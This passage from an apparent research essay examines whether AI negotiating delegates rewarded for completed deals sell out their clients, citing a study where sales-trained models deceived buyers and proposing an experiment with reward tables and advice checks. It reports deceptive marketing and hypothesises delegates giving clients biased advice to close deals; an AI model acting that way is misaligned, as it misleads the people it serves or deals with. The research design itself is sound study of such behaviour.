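There is also evidence that training a model to sell can make it less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers in a simulated market. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The models worked for sellers and deceived buyers, so the experiment did not test whether a delegate would mislead its own client to finish a deal.

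*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) changes the instructions instead of the training. In one version, a shopping delegate reads that the user wants it to complete the purchase and that recommending a product does not count as finishing the task. An advisory version omits this. The test scores only how far the delegate goes toward buying, so it can detect pressure to complete a purchase but not whether the client pays more as a result.

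### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes what a company earns from a completed deal and then measures the price its client gets. Wu and Maier and their colleagues varied a commission, but there was nothing to negotiate. Bergemann and colleagues measured prices without varying the fee. Other studies change whom a delegate works for, or keep its goal fixed to measure its skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does the latter for bargaining between firms in a supply chain.

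A direct test could train three identical copies of one model on the same negotiations, each with a different reward. The table shows the reward each copy would receive for four possible outcomes of the earlier house sale, in which the client's fallback was $290,000.

| Outcome | Reward for completion | Reward of 1.5% of the price | Reward equal to the client's full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $285,000 | 1 | $4,275 | −$5,000 |
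| Sale at $300,000 | 1 | $4,500 | $10,000 |
| Sale at $306,000 | 1 | $4,590 | $16,000 |
| No deal | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The copy trained on the percentage earns 98 percent as much from selling at $300,000 as from selling at $306,000, compared with only 63 percent for the copy trained on the client's gain. The percentage copy should therefore behave almost like the copy trained on completion, and both should accept $285,000, which leaves the client worse off than no deal.

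Some training methods would erase the difference the experiment is meant to test. Bergemann and colleagues had the model attempt each negotiation eight times, then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts end in a sale, the scores are the same whether the reward is 1.5 percent of the price or the client's full gain. The model would then learn to bargain as hard for a small commission as for a large one. Dividing every reward by one fixed number for each type of pay would preserve the difference.

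The buyers could be simple programs, each with a hidden limit and a known chance of leaving after a refusal. The researchers could then calculate the best policy and compare each copy with it. Some buyers should have limits below $290,000, to test whether the delegate will walk away. The main result should be the client's average gain over all negotiations, including those that fail. The researchers should repeat the training several times for each reward, since thousands of negotiations by one trained copy still reflect a single training run.

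A second version would leave the model untrained and change only one sentence in its instructions. For three groups, the sentence would say that the model's company earns a fixed sum per deal, a percentage, or a share of the client's full gain. For a fourth, it would say that the company earns the same monthly fee whatever happens. If all four groups bargained alike, but differently from a model whose instructions didn't mention pay, the effect would come from the mention of money, not the incentive. The trained copies' instructions should not mention pay, so that any difference among them comes from the reward.

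Each delegate should also advise the client in writing before a deal closes. The researchers would know the buyer's limit and the chance of losing the sale, so they could check whether advice to accept was sound given what the delegate knew. If the completion copy settled early and also told clients that no better offer was likely, it would be giving the biased advice that Levitt and Syverson could only infer from sale prices.

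Researchers could later run the same comparison in a setting such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market where AI delegates search for one another, negotiate and pay. Delegates could also choose whom to deal with there, so researchers could measure how much of a client's loss comes from weak bargaining and how much from dealing with the sellers who pay the fee.
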